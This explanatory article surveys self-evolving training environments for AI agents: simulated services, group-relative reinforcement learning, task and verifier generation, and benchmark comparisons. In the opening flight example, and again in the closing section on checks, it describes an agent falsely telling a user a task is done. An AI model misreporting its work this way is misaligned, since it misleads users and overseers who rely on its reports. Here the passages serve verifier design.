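# Self-evolving training environments for AI agents

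## What a self-evolving training environment is

A self-evolving training environment is a collection of simulated online services, such as a shop, a bank or an airline's booking desk, used to train an AI agent. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Software repeatedly tests the agent in these services, looks for its weaknesses, writes new exercises that target them and trains the agent on those exercises. Researchers build such environments because a fixed set of exercises becomes much less useful as the agent improves.

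In one pass through the loop, a simulated customer might ask the agent to move a booking from a morning flight to an evening one. The agent books an evening seat and tells the customer that the change is done, but it never cancels the morning seat. A program compares the airline's database with the correct result, finds two reservations where there should be one, and records a failure. A second language model reads the log of this run together with other failures and writes a diagnosis that the agent treats a change as a purchase and leaves the old record in place. A model then uses the diagnosis to write new tasks in which the same mistake is easy to make, such as moving only one of two travellers on a shared booking. The agent tries each new task several times, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to make the actions in successful runs more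 likely. The agent then takes new tests. If it now cancels the old seat, the next diagnosis will concern a different mistake.

The flight case is invented, but systems from 2026 follow this pattern. *Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance, divides the work into rounds. Each round begins by testing the current agent on newly written tasks in an arena, which is a set of services. A diagnosis model receives the logs of failed runs, error statistics and descriptions of the services, and returns a ranked list of services on which the agent performs poorly, with guidelines for new tasks. The system enlarges the databases of those services, generates targeted tasks and resumes training. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment in smaller steps, adding four or eight new tasks after every 64 or 128 runs while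 training continues. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, calls the first approach asynchronous co-evolution, where agent and environment take turns changing, and the second synchronous co-evolution, where both change within one training cycle.

### Agents, services and tasks

A tool is a function, such as a flight search or a cancellation, that the model calls by writing its name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A simulated service is a database plus the tools that read and change it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test for customer-service agents, simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read these records and six that change them.

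Real services offer their tools in many formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard that lets a model discover and call a service's tools. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect one simple agent program to services as different as the note-taking application Notion and a PostgreSQL database. MCP is useful for training because a simulated calendar can give the agent the same interface as a real one.

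A task consists of a service in a starting state, a request, and a check that decides success. Wang and colleagues write it as *x* = (*E*, *u*, *c*), where *E* is the service with its tools, rules and starting records, *u* describes what the user wants and how a simulated user should behave, and *c* is the check, which returns 1 or 0. A check, often called a "verifier", can be code that inspects the final database, a list of criteria, or another language model acting as judge. In the telecom part of τ²-Bench, for example, a short function tests whether the customer's phone has service again. An attempt, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete run of the agent on a task.

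To make a single tool call, a model only has to turn a request, such as a question about the weather in Oslo, into the right function with the right arguments. Working with a service whose state changes is harder, partly because the order of the steps matters. In the flight-booking example in *Agent-World*, the agent has to check that seats remain, make the booking and then update a calendar, and later steps depend on records that earlier ones change. A premature booking stays in the database until the agent notices and reverses it. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the agent sees only what its tools return, so it won't see a reservation it doesn't look up. This kind of setting is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the actor must infer the true state from incomplete observations.

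Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. The models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 17.4 tool calls per task. If each call had an independent 98 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete 17 calls without an error about 71 per cent of the time. This calculation is crude because an agent can recover from an error, but long runs were also unreliable in practice. The best model in their September 2025 comparison, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, succeeded in 52.6 per cent of single attempts but solved only 33.9 per cent of the tasks in all four attempts.

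Researchers measure the results of training on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Six of them come up often in work on tool-using agents:

- τ²-Bench: customer-service conversations in retail, airline and telecom settings; in telecom the simulated user also operates a phone.
- BFCL V4, the fourth version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard: choosing the right functions and arguments, in single calls and longer exchanges.
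- MCPMark: 127 multi-step jobs in Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser.
- Toolathlon: long workflows that cross several everyday applications.
- MCP-Atlas: tool use on real MCP servers, the programs through which services expose their tools.
- SWE-bench Verified: repairing real faults in open-source Python projects, with the projects' own tests as the check.

### Learning from a group of attempts

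Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A success is more informative on a task that the agent almost never solves than on one it always solves, so the training method needs a baseline to compare the reward against. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to predict the agent's expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline.

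Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that second network. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The method comes from work on a mathematical model at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both *Agent-World* and Wang and colleagues use it with eight attempts per task. Each attempt receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

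advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text and tool calls in the two successful attempts and lowers it for those in the six failures, weighted by the advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any probability too far from its old value in one update, and the standard version also penalises distance from a reference copy of the model.

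| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore adjusts the agent strongly after a rare success or a rare failure. The adjustment applies to the whole attempt. If the agent rebooked the flight correctly after three pointless searches, training makes both the searches and the rebooking more likely.

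The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* points out. The values above follow the formula in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), which divides by the full group size of eight to compute the variance. Dividing by seven, as statisticians do for a sample, gives +1.62 and −0.54. Wang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the values +0.75 and −0.25. They leave out this step because their reward includes partial credit for failed attempts. When all eight attempts fail, the rewards differ only slightly, because of partial credit and a few penalties, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would make those differences look as large as the gap between success and failure.

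When rewards are either 1 or 0 and the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) None of the group's eight long conversations then contributes to updating the agent's parameters. The method can learn only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail.

### Why a fixed set of tasks runs dry

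Mixed groups become rarer as an agent improves. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts all end the same way is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is below 1 per cent at *p* = 0.5, 43 per cent at 0.9 or 0.1, and 66 per cent at 0.95 or 0.05. As an agent gets better at a fixed list of tasks, it comes to solve many of them too reliably to learn much from them, while it may never solve the hardest ones often enough to learn much from those.

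*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of mathematics problems the model answered correctly in every attempt kept rising during training. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail. Dynamic sampling was the last of several techniques added in sequence, and the score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 42 to 50 when it was added. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding uniform groups saves computation on the update but leaves hard problems without a signal and concentrates training on a narrow band of middling ones. It proposes adapting the sampling to each problem so that hard ones can still produce a success. Like dynamic sampling, this method adds no new problems to the list.

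Wang and colleagues trained agents in simulated services using ordinary GRPO on fixed tasks, and measured how often every attempt in a group had the same result. In the airline service, which had 30 training tasks, 45.3 per cent of groups passed every attempt, 11.8 per cent failed every attempt, and 43.0 per cent were mixed. In a banking service, the share of all-pass groups rose from 18.0 per cent in the first half of training to 22.3 per cent in the second. This modest rise is consistent with a gradual decline in the supply of useful tasks. The airline figures fit that pattern less well, because the share of uniform groups stayed near 57 per cent in both halves. Most of the airline tasks were of little use from the start, probably because the agent had already learned from recorded airline cases before reinforcement learning began.

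### From fixed tasks to environments that change

Researchers first responded to this problem by choosing better among existing tasks. In their survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) begin with curriculum methods, which sample the tasks on which a learner is making progress. They then describe methods that replay old game levels from which the agent can still learn, followed by regret-based selection, which favours settings where the agent trails a stronger reference. Other researchers began to generate new tasks near the limit of the learner's ability, at first mainly as goals for simulated robots. Most of the language-model versions in the survey date from 2025 and 2026. Some set the difficulty of new tasks by the agent's success rate, and others turn its failed attempts into new tasks.

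In newer, self-evolving environments, the agent's results determine what comes next. Generating tasks in bulk does not by itself make an environment self-evolving. For example, the telecom part of τ²-Bench has a program that combines 15 groups of small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, into 2,285 different tasks. The program does not adjust to how any agent performs, so the difficulty stays where the designers set it.

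### What "self-evolving" covers

"Self-evolving" is also used more broadly. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that uses its own attempts or feedback to modify its parameters, context, tools or architecture in order to perform better later. It also requires that the change come from experience and address the agent's own limits, that the change persist, and that the system start some of its exploration or learning itself. An agent that writes lessons into a lasting memory and never retrains could meet all three conditions. The survey sorts methods by what evolves, when, how and where. They range from "proto-evolution", such as repeated rounds of prompting with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which the system diagnoses and rebuilds itself without people. The survey excludes ordinary curriculum learning because it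 reorders a static dataset and changes only parameters.

Zong and colleagues draw the line that matters most here. An agent that improves alone still faces fixed tasks and fixed feedback, whereas in co-evolution at least two parts of the system change and put pressure on each other. They describe three stages: agents that adapt to one another in a fixed environment, agents and environments that adapt together, and systems that also revise the rules of their own evolution. For the middle stage they write

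(*A*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁) = Ω(*A*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *τ*ₜ)

An update rule Ω, designed by people, produces the next agent *A* and the next environment *E* from the current ones and the record of attempts *τ*. Self-evolving training environments belong to this stage, mostly to the part in which the tasks change. A model that writes tasks counts as environment under this scheme because it does not compete or collaborate with the agent inside the task. Li and colleagues use a different classification, in which an environment can be a neural network whose parameters change, tasks can become harder to match the agent, or environments can grow in number and variety. *Agent-World* combines the last two, using services made of ordinary code and databases.

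It is debatable how much of this process deserves the prefix "self". *Agent-World* trains versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but a separate and much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, builds the services, writes the tasks and diagnoses the failures. Wang and colleagues also use an outside model, Kimi-K3, to diagnose failures and write tasks. People chose those models and wrote the update rule. The loop can run without a person at each pass, but the agent does not direct its own training.

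## How the simulated services are built

*Agent-World* builds its services almost without human programmers. Given a theme such as hotels or calendars, the language model GPT-OSS-120B collects records for a database, enlarges the database, and writes the tools an agent will use to read or change it.

### From a theme to a working service

The themes come from three kinds of document. The first is listings of real servers on Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers. Each listing has a structured file that describes the server's data and defines its tools. The second is tool documentation, which the researchers extracted from open datasets of tool use. They then had a language model infer what kind of service each set of tools would belong to. The third is product requirement documents, in which companies set out what planned software must do and how people in the industry will use it.

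For each theme, a research agent alternates between searching for data and processing it until it has saved a set of structured files. The agent is GPT-OSS-120B with a search engine, a browser, a code compiler and an operating system. Earlier projects mostly had language models make up the records, but *Agent-World* argues that the web already holds plenty of structured data, much of it kept up to date.

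A single pass usually produces a small database with a simple structure, so the system sends the research agent back to add to it:

*D*ₙ₊₁ = φ(*D*ₙ, *m*, *T*)

Here *D*ₙ is the database after *n* rounds, *m* is the theme, *T* is the set of tools the research agent can use, and φ is the enrichment step. The published procedure has no separate check that new records agree with old ones, so a hotel could gain a room type that its price list lacks.

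A coding agent then writes candidate tools for the finished database, along with unit tests for them. Each test is a small program that calls a tool with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The system keeps a tool if its Python code compiles and it passes more than half of its tests. It drops any service that doesn't have at least one valid tool and one valid test.

This threshold is low, because compiling catches little beyond syntax errors and a tool with five tests needs to pass only three. If a tool behaves correctly in 70 per cent of situations and each of five tests samples one situation independently, the tool has an 84 per cent chance of being kept. For example, a cancellation tool in an airline service might mark a booking as cancelled but never release the seat. If three tests check the booking's status and two check the number of free seats, the tool is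 kept and the agent trains with the faulty version.

A lenient threshold is defensible because the coding agent also writes the tests, and a strict one would reject sound tools over faulty tests. But if the agent gets the refund rules wrong, it will probably put the same mistake into the tool and its tests, and the tool will pass them all. The system later drops any task that a trial agent doesn't solve at least twice in five runs, which removes most tasks that need a tool that always crashes. A fault that produces the same wrong record every time can still get through, because the system computes its reference answers by running the same tools.

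In one published run, an agent using a population data service asked a tool for a mathematical constant, received nothing, and calculated the value from a table of logarithms that another tool could read. Real services also have gaps, so such faults might teach an agent to recover from them. *Agent-World* does not test this by varying the threshold.

The pipeline produced 1,978 services with 19,822 tools, an average of ten per service, though some have more than 40. To sort the services, the researchers clustered their themes into 50 groups and had GPT-OSS-120B label each group. Three human annotators then merged the labels into 20 top-level categories, because the researchers expected a model working alone to produce formulaic and biased labels.

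In the six services that the paper describes in detail, public facts are mostly real, while private records are mostly invented because real ones are rarely published. An app-store service holds saved listings for Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp, and a small library holds the titles and abstracts of ten research papers. The calendar service contains 34 made-up meetings, and the mailbox has 2,000 synthetic emails alongside a real archive from the energy company Enron.

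These six services have 60 tools between them, and only one, which books a hotel room, writes a lasting record. An agent can't create an event in the calendar or send a message from the mailbox. The researchers picked the six as illustrations, so the proportion may differ across the whole collection, and a shop in another of their examples processes returns. Still, an agent trained mainly on lookups gets little practice at avoiding the mistakes that make changing records hard, such as leaving an old reservation in place.

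### A language model in place of the service

A language model can also simulate a service without a database or code. It receives the agent's tool call and writes a plausible reply, so setting up a new service taklittle more than a description. The format of the replies can be quite realistic because the model was trained on the documentation of many real services. But the model invents the records and rules as the conversation goes along, and has to reconstruct them from the text at each call. After 20 calls, it might offer the agent a seat that the agent has already booked. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) rate this kind of simulation as easy to expand and control, but inconsistent from one call to the next and not reproducible over time.

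Agents trained on simulated replies have had very mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared several training sets on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-assistant jobs across nine simulated apps. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 26.4 per cent of the harder jobs without extra training. Training on ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, two older datasets with simulated replies, lowered that to 12.4 and 15.7 per cent. SimSAT, which simulates much longer jobs, raised it to 65.4 per cent, and the Apple team's own services, written as code, raised it to 77.0 per cent. The SimSAT result suggests that the older datasets did badly largely because their tasks were too simple. It also shows that simulation can work, although SimSAT used a strong teacher model.

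*Agent-World* reports that Simulator-8B, an agent trained with this approach, averaged 31.8 per cent on the customer service tasks in τ²-Bench, against 26.2 per cent for untrained Qwen3-8B. What it learned there did not carry over to the other tools in the multi-turn part of BFCL V4, where it scored 4.1 per cent and untrained Qwen3-8B scored 35.4 per cent.

### Services written wholly as programs

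A language model can instead write the service once as code, after which ordinary software handles the agent's calls. *Agent World Model* (2026) divides such a service into three parts. A database defines the possible states, an interface layer defines what the agent can do and see and how each call changes the state, and verification code supplies the reward. Because the database stores each change, a seat the agent has booked stays booked for the rest of the run. *Agent-World* has much the same design, and the main difference is that it searches the web for its records.

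Song and colleagues used a language model to build 191 services. The model read existing tool-use tasks and inferred what service each would need. It then planned the records, rules and tools, and wrote each service as a single Python program. Two other models tested each program for 100 rounds. One of them, which could not see the code, sent both valid calls and invalid ones, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other read the code, the reply and the change in the database, and judged whether the tool had behaved properly. The team discarded any service that passed fewer than 85 per cent of the rounds. A service cost about one dollar to build, and testing accounted for three quarters of that.

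The 85 per cent threshold applies to the average over a whole service, whereas *Agent-World* applies its 50 per cent threshold to each tool, so the higher figure is less strict than it looks. The services of Song and colleagues have about 19 tools each. If the test calls were spread evenly, two of those tools could fail every time and the service could still score about 89 per cent. The separate judge and the invalid calls are probably the better safeguard, since the invalid calls show whether a service refuses calls it should refuse.

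Such a program gets cause and effect right, but its contents are invented, including the business rules. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may differ from those of real systems. Their services also have no slow replies, network faults or realistic patterns of error. An agent could learn to expect every call to return promptly and every rule to be as tidy as one written by a language model.

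Some projects base the program on something that already exists. *AutoForge* (2025) starts from tool documentation and generates a matching database and Python tools. This makes the interface more realistic, but Song and colleagues object that it depends on tools somebody has already collected and has no automatic check on the quality of the resulting service. *AutoForge* also trains with simulated users, who behave so erratically that its learning algorithm has to compensate. AutoWebWorld, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, gives up some realism so that software can list and verify every possible path through a website. It models the site as a finite state machine, which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them.

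*Agent-World* compares agents from several of these projects on τ²-Bench, all with about 8 billion parameters. The agent from *Agent World Model* averaged 34.4 per cent, the one from *EnvScaler* 37.9, and the one from ScaleEnv, another project that generates its services from scratch, 38.5. *Agent-World* reports 61.8 for its own agent, but that figure matches the average of the retail and telecom scores alone. The average is 54.6 when the airline score is included, as it is for the other agents. The lead is still large, but it can't be credited to web-mined databases, because the agents' initial training also differed. The *Agent-World* agent first imitated 40,000 runs by a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, while Song and colleagues used about 9,000 runs by a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

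### Running servers with resettable state

For the IBM study *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) built 20 MCP servers with 343 tools, covering banking, trading, email, travel, smart-home devices and other fields. They call these environments live, meaning that the servers are running programs that respond during training. The bank has no real customers, and the servers' accounts and rules are invented, like those of the programs in the previous section.

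The simulated services behave like real ones when used. The agent reaches them through the same protocol, a transfer lowers a balance, and a purchase fails if the balance is too low or the coupon has expired. A stored table of past replies, which some earlier projects used, would not reproduce these failures because they depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Each attempt also has its own session with its own copy of the state, and a reset restores the same starting records. Group-based training depends on this. Abdelaziz and colleagues run 16 attempts at each task and compare their rewards. If the attempts shared one database, an early attempt could buy the last ticket and cause the others to fail, so the differences in reward would partly reflect luck.

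Before generating requests, software calls the servers' read-only tools to find out which accounts, cities or devices exist, so that a request doesn't mention a customer who is missing from the database. Afterwards it replays each generated conversation on a freshly reset server and discards those in which more than 30 per cent of the calls produce errors, which is again a fairly generous limit.

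The main weakness is coverage, because every new field requires a new server, and 20 servers expose an agent to a narrower range of situations than 1,978. Even so, reinforcement learning on the servers raised each of the four tested models' τ²-Bench average by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Training the same models to imitate the recorded conversations left three of the four below their untrained scores. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent with imitation but rose to 29.3 per cent with reinforcement learning.

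### Conversations simulated in advance

Imitation has worked better at a larger scale. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a 102-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. Upstage's pipeline expanded existing tool specifications into new sets of tools, modelled which tools depend on which, and defined each tool's parameters and expected return values. One simulator then wrote single jobs at three levels of difficulty. Another wrote dialogues in which a simulated user gradually reveals a goal and asks follow-up questions about the results. Together, the simulators produced about 339,000 training examples.

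This data is realistic in how the user gradually explains the goal, but the tools and their replies are invented. The agent has no service to act on, so it can't try a different call and see what happens. It learns from mistakes only if the simulator has written them into the script, along with a recovery. If the script contains an impossible reply, the agent learns to treat that reply as normal.

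Upstage reports that training on this data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, brought the model to 60 points on τ²-Bench. Abdelaziz and colleagues got much weaker results from imitation, but Solar Open had about 25 times as many examples and more than 12 times as many parameters as their largest models. The final model was also trained with reinforcement learning, part of it on simulated tool use, and scored 52.4 per cent in the airline service, 55.6 in telecom and 59.3 in retail. All three scores are below 60, so any weighted average of them is too. Either the later training reduced the model's skill or Upstage measured the two results under different conditions.

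### How much the number of services matters

If agents learn general habits from variety, a large collection of rough services may be more useful than a small collection of careful ones. *Agent-World* tested this by training agents with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 services. The researchers measured each agent on four parts of existing benchmarks: the PostgreSQL tasks in MCPMark, web search and multi-turn function calling in BFCL V4, and the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. The average score rose from 18.4 per cent with no services to 38.5 per cent with all of them. It rose most between 10 and 100 services and between 100 and 500, then continued to rise more slowly.

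Web search rose from 7 to 47 per cent, which added 10 points to the four-part average, about half of the total gain. The PostgreSQL jobs rose from 4.8 to 19.9 per cent and added nearly 4 points. Multi-turn function calling and the airline together added the remaining 6.

The experiment varies the number of services but leaves much else uncontrolled, including the baseline. The average score at zero services, 18.4 per cent, is the score of untrained Qwen3-8B on these four tests in the paper's main results. Agents in *Agent-World* normally imitate those 40,000 recorded runs before reinforcement learning begins, so the rise from zero services may include the whole effect of that imitation. A better baseline would be an agent that had gone through the imitation stage and then practised on the same number of tasks from one or two services.

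Adding services also adds tools, records and subjects. Going from ten services to 100 makes it possible to cover 20 categories. The description of the experiment doesn't give the number of tasks or training steps for each point on the curve, so the larger collections may simply have provided more training. With only ten services, the score must also depend on which ten the researchers drew.

Song and colleagues ran a similar test, which had the same problem. Their agent improved most between 0 and 20 services and more slowly after that, but they drew the services from a fixed dataset, so runs with fewer services also had fewer examples. In a more informative experiment, they trained one agent on the half of their services most similar to those in BFCL and another agent on the other half. The two scored about the same, which suggests that the agents were learning general ways of working with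 tools rather than the details of particular subjects.

Szot and colleagues trained 849 models of four sizes on services that a language model had written as code. They varied four quantities separately: the number of apps *A*, the number of task instructions per app *T*, the number of alternative databases for each instruction *S*, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database *D*. The total number of tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*, so when they hold that total fixed, adding apps reduces the number of tasks in each.

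The best division depended on the total. For the model with 9 billion parameters, 8 apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Alternative databases followed the same pattern. One per instruction was enough for up to 512 tasks, but beyond 4,096 it paid to reuse each instruction with four different databases. The researchers summarise the results in a formula:

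score = σ(*c*₀ + *c*₁ log₂(*A* · *S* · *D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ log₂ *T*)^ν

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other constants are fitted to the data. The first factor sets a ceiling on performance, which rises with the variety and clutter of the services. The second determines how close the agent gets to that ceiling and rises with the number of tasks per app. If there are few tasks, spreading them over many apps raises the ceiling, but the agent won't come near it. Szot and colleagues fitted the formula to their cheaper training runs and used it to predict the most expensive quarter. On a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the best result observed, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

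It would be a mistake to carry their app counts straight over to *Agent-World*, because the projects mean very different things by one service:

| Project | Services | Tools | Typical tools per service | Tools that change records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | 19,822 | 10 (mean) | 1 of 60 in six published examples |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | about 3,550 | 19 (mean) | 44% |
| Szot and colleagues | 64 | 10,472 | 144 (median) | 60% |
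| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 20 | 343 | 17 (mean) | not counted |

Apple's 64 apps have more than half as many tools as the *Agent-World* collection, and most of those tools change something. Szot and colleagues also trained their agents only by imitation, on tasks that stay within one app, so the balance could be different for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

They compared training on two sets of 32,768 tasks. The first had 32 apps and one database per instruction, and the second had 64 apps, four databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. On the harder AppWorld jobs, the model with 9 billion parameters scored 53.0 per cent after training on the first set and 56.2 per cent after training on the more varied second set. It scored 26.4 per cent without this training.

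## How tasks and their checks are generated

The request and the check have to agree. If the request is for the cheapest hotel room but the check accepts only a different one, training penalises the agent for doing the job correctly. Thousands of answers are too many to work out by hand, so the software that generates the tasks also computes the answers. *Agent-World* does this by running either a sequence of tool calls or a short program. Wang and colleagues run a list of actions that a model has derived from a company's written rules.

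### Working backwards from tool calls

For some of its tasks, *Agent-World* finds a solution first and writes the request last. It begins with a graph that connects all the tools of a service, and a language model gives each connection a weight:

- 3 if the second tool needs an input that only the first can supply. Looking up an order, for example, requires the number that the ordering tool returned.
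- 2 if the second tool can use the first one's output but could also get its input elsewhere.
- 1 if neither tool needs anything from the other.

Connections of weight 3 run in one direction, and the others run both ways. The software then takes a random walk through the graph, starting at a tool that doesn't depend on an earlier one and favouring connections with higher weights. *Agent-World* doesn't state how weights become probabilities, so the example below assumes that each probability is proportional to the weight. The example's weights are made up, but its tools come from the project's hotel service.

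| Current tool | Possible next tools, with weights | Next tool chosen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a place | Search hotels 2, hotel details 1, book 1, list facilities 1 | Search hotels | 2/5 |
| Search hotels | Hotel details 3, find a place 2, book 2, list facilities 1 | Hotel details | 3/8 |
| Hotel details | Book 3, find a place 1, list facilities 1 | Book | 3/5 |

This walk has a probability of 2/5 × 3/8 × 3/5, or 9 per cent. If every available tool were equally likely at each step, it would be 2 per cent. The weights make sensible sequences more common but still allow odd ones, such as booking a room straight after looking up a city.

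Next, the software fills in the arguments. If one tool depends on another, the software passes along the earlier tool's output. Otherwise, it picks a valid value from the database at random. A language model removes redundant calls and checks that the sequence makes sense, and the software then runs the edited sequence. In the hotel example, the first call turns "Hangzhou" into coordinates, the search returns hotels for 25 June, the hotel details include room prices, and the last call books a standard room for, say, 480 yuan.

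A language model finalizes the request only after receiving the tools' results. It might write, "Please book me the cheapest room you can find in Hangzhou for the night of 25 June, and tell me the price." The request must not mention tools or the structure of the database, so the agent has to work out the steps itself. The model also writes a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging attempts.

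Running the calls first shows that the task has a solution, but there may be other correct solutions. If the request had asked for "a comfortable room for under 600 yuan", three rooms might qualify while the reference answer lists only one. The walk may also have picked the room at random, so the model has to invent a reason for the choice afterwards. If the reason in the request is too vague, the check will reject good attempts.

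*ToolSpace* (2026) also starts with sequences of calls and writes requests to match them. It keeps a task only if repeating the original sequence passes every check, which is an easy way to catch checks that reject the known solution. However, some checks look at the state of the service partway through the task, and these might reject an agent that takes a different but valid route.

*Agent-World* makes tasks harder by lengthening the walks, using more low-weight connections, and rewriting requests to reveal less.

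### Requests that need a program

A fixed sequence of tool calls is poorly suited to requests that involve repetition or conditions. For these, *Agent-World* has a language model write a request from descriptions of the tools and the database, then write a Python program that solves it. If the program crashes, the model uses the error message to repair the code. Once the program runs, it supplies the reference answer. The model then uses the request, program and answer to write a checking script, which can inspect both the agent's answer and the database. Code-as-Task, a format for agents that write their own tasks, also combines a request with a solution and checking code.

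A task for the project's food-delivery service might ask which customer has spent the most on delivered orders from restaurants more than three kilometres away. The solution could look like this:

```python
totals = {}
for user in list_users():
    name = user["name"]
    for order in list_user_orders(user["user_id"], status="delivered"):
        if get_distance(user["user_id"], order["store_id"]) > 3000:
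            totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + order["total_price"]
answer = max(totals, key=totals.get)
```

The checking script would then compare the agent's answer with the name that this program found.

The program contains a mistake that the repair step would miss, because the code runs without an error. The program adds up spending by name, so it treats two customers called Li Wei as one person. Their combined total might be the highest even if neither of them spent the most. The wrong name would then become the reference answer, and the checking script would reject any agent that kept the two customers apart.

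### Tasks built from policy rules

Sometimes the right response to a request is to refuse it. A walk through a tool graph is unlikely to produce such a task, because it is designed to produce calls that work. Wang and colleagues start from the rules that the agent has to follow. Their outside model, Kimi-K3, receives a description of a weakness to target and builds a task in four steps:

1. *Find the deciding rules.* In the banking service, the rules are spread over 698 documents. Kimi-K3 searches or opens documents one step at a time, for up to eight steps, and lists the relevant rules with a quotation for each. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in the documents.
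2. *Write the records and the correct actions.* Kimi-K3 invents a customer with accounts and transactions to which the rules apply, writes instructions for the simulated customer, and lists the tool calls that a correct agent would make. It also adds a lure that invites the mistake, such as a customer who keeps insisting or a balance just below a threshold.
3. *Execute the actions.* Software runs the calls on a fresh copy of the service. Every call must succeed, and the agent must be able to learn every identifier from the records or the conversation. A program also compares the facts that matter with the records, for example that an account due for closure really has a balance of zero. Kimi-K3 receives any errors and tries to repair the task.
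4. *Review the task.* In a separate call, Kimi-K3 reads the full rule documents and looks for reasons to reject the task. The correct outcome must follow from the rules and be the only one possible. The records must be consistent, and the customer's instructions must contain everything the customer needs to say without giving away the solution. The targeted mistake must also cause the agent to fail the check.

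One task was based on an audit of cash-machine fees in which the agent had missed an error. In the new version, a customer with three accounts points out a duplicate $3 fee and asks the agent to check all the fees for November. The duplicate is an obvious error meant to distract the agent from a second one. The same account was also charged $20 on a $600 foreign withdrawal, although the bank's rule sets the fee at 3 per cent, which is $18. An agent that misses this second error refunds $2 too little, so the final database differs from the correct one.

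In the first 45 training steps in banking, the pipeline accepted 97 tasks from 114 jobs, or 85 per cent. It accepted 50 of 54 tasks aimed at mistakes the agent made only some of the time, but only 26 of 35 harder versions of tasks the agent had mastered. The harder versions use similar-looking records and more insistent customers, which probably makes it more difficult to ensure that only one outcome is defensible.

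An acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, because Kimi-K3 both builds and reviews the tasks and may make the same mistake in both steps. The quotation check stops the model from inventing a rule, but not from misreading a real one. Executing a task can also miss policy violations, because a bank's software will often carry out a transfer that the bank's policy forbids.

The method produces many tasks in which the agent has to refuse a request. Wang and colleagues also ran it before training, starting from 141 situations they had written themselves. It produced 932 tasks, and in 580 of them the customer asks for something the rules don't allow. In most of these, the customer gives up after one or two attempts and makes another request.

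In banking, a task can train only behaviour that affects the database. Kimi-K3's instructions are to turn down a job if the right response would be only to explain a rule or transfer the customer to a person, because the check can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

### What each kind of check can see

Wang and colleagues grade a banking attempt by running the correct actions on a fresh database and comparing the result with the agent's database, field by field. The agent can reach that result by any route, but it can't pass just by claiming success. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make it a principle when writing checks to trust the database over the conversation wherever the database can settle a question, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

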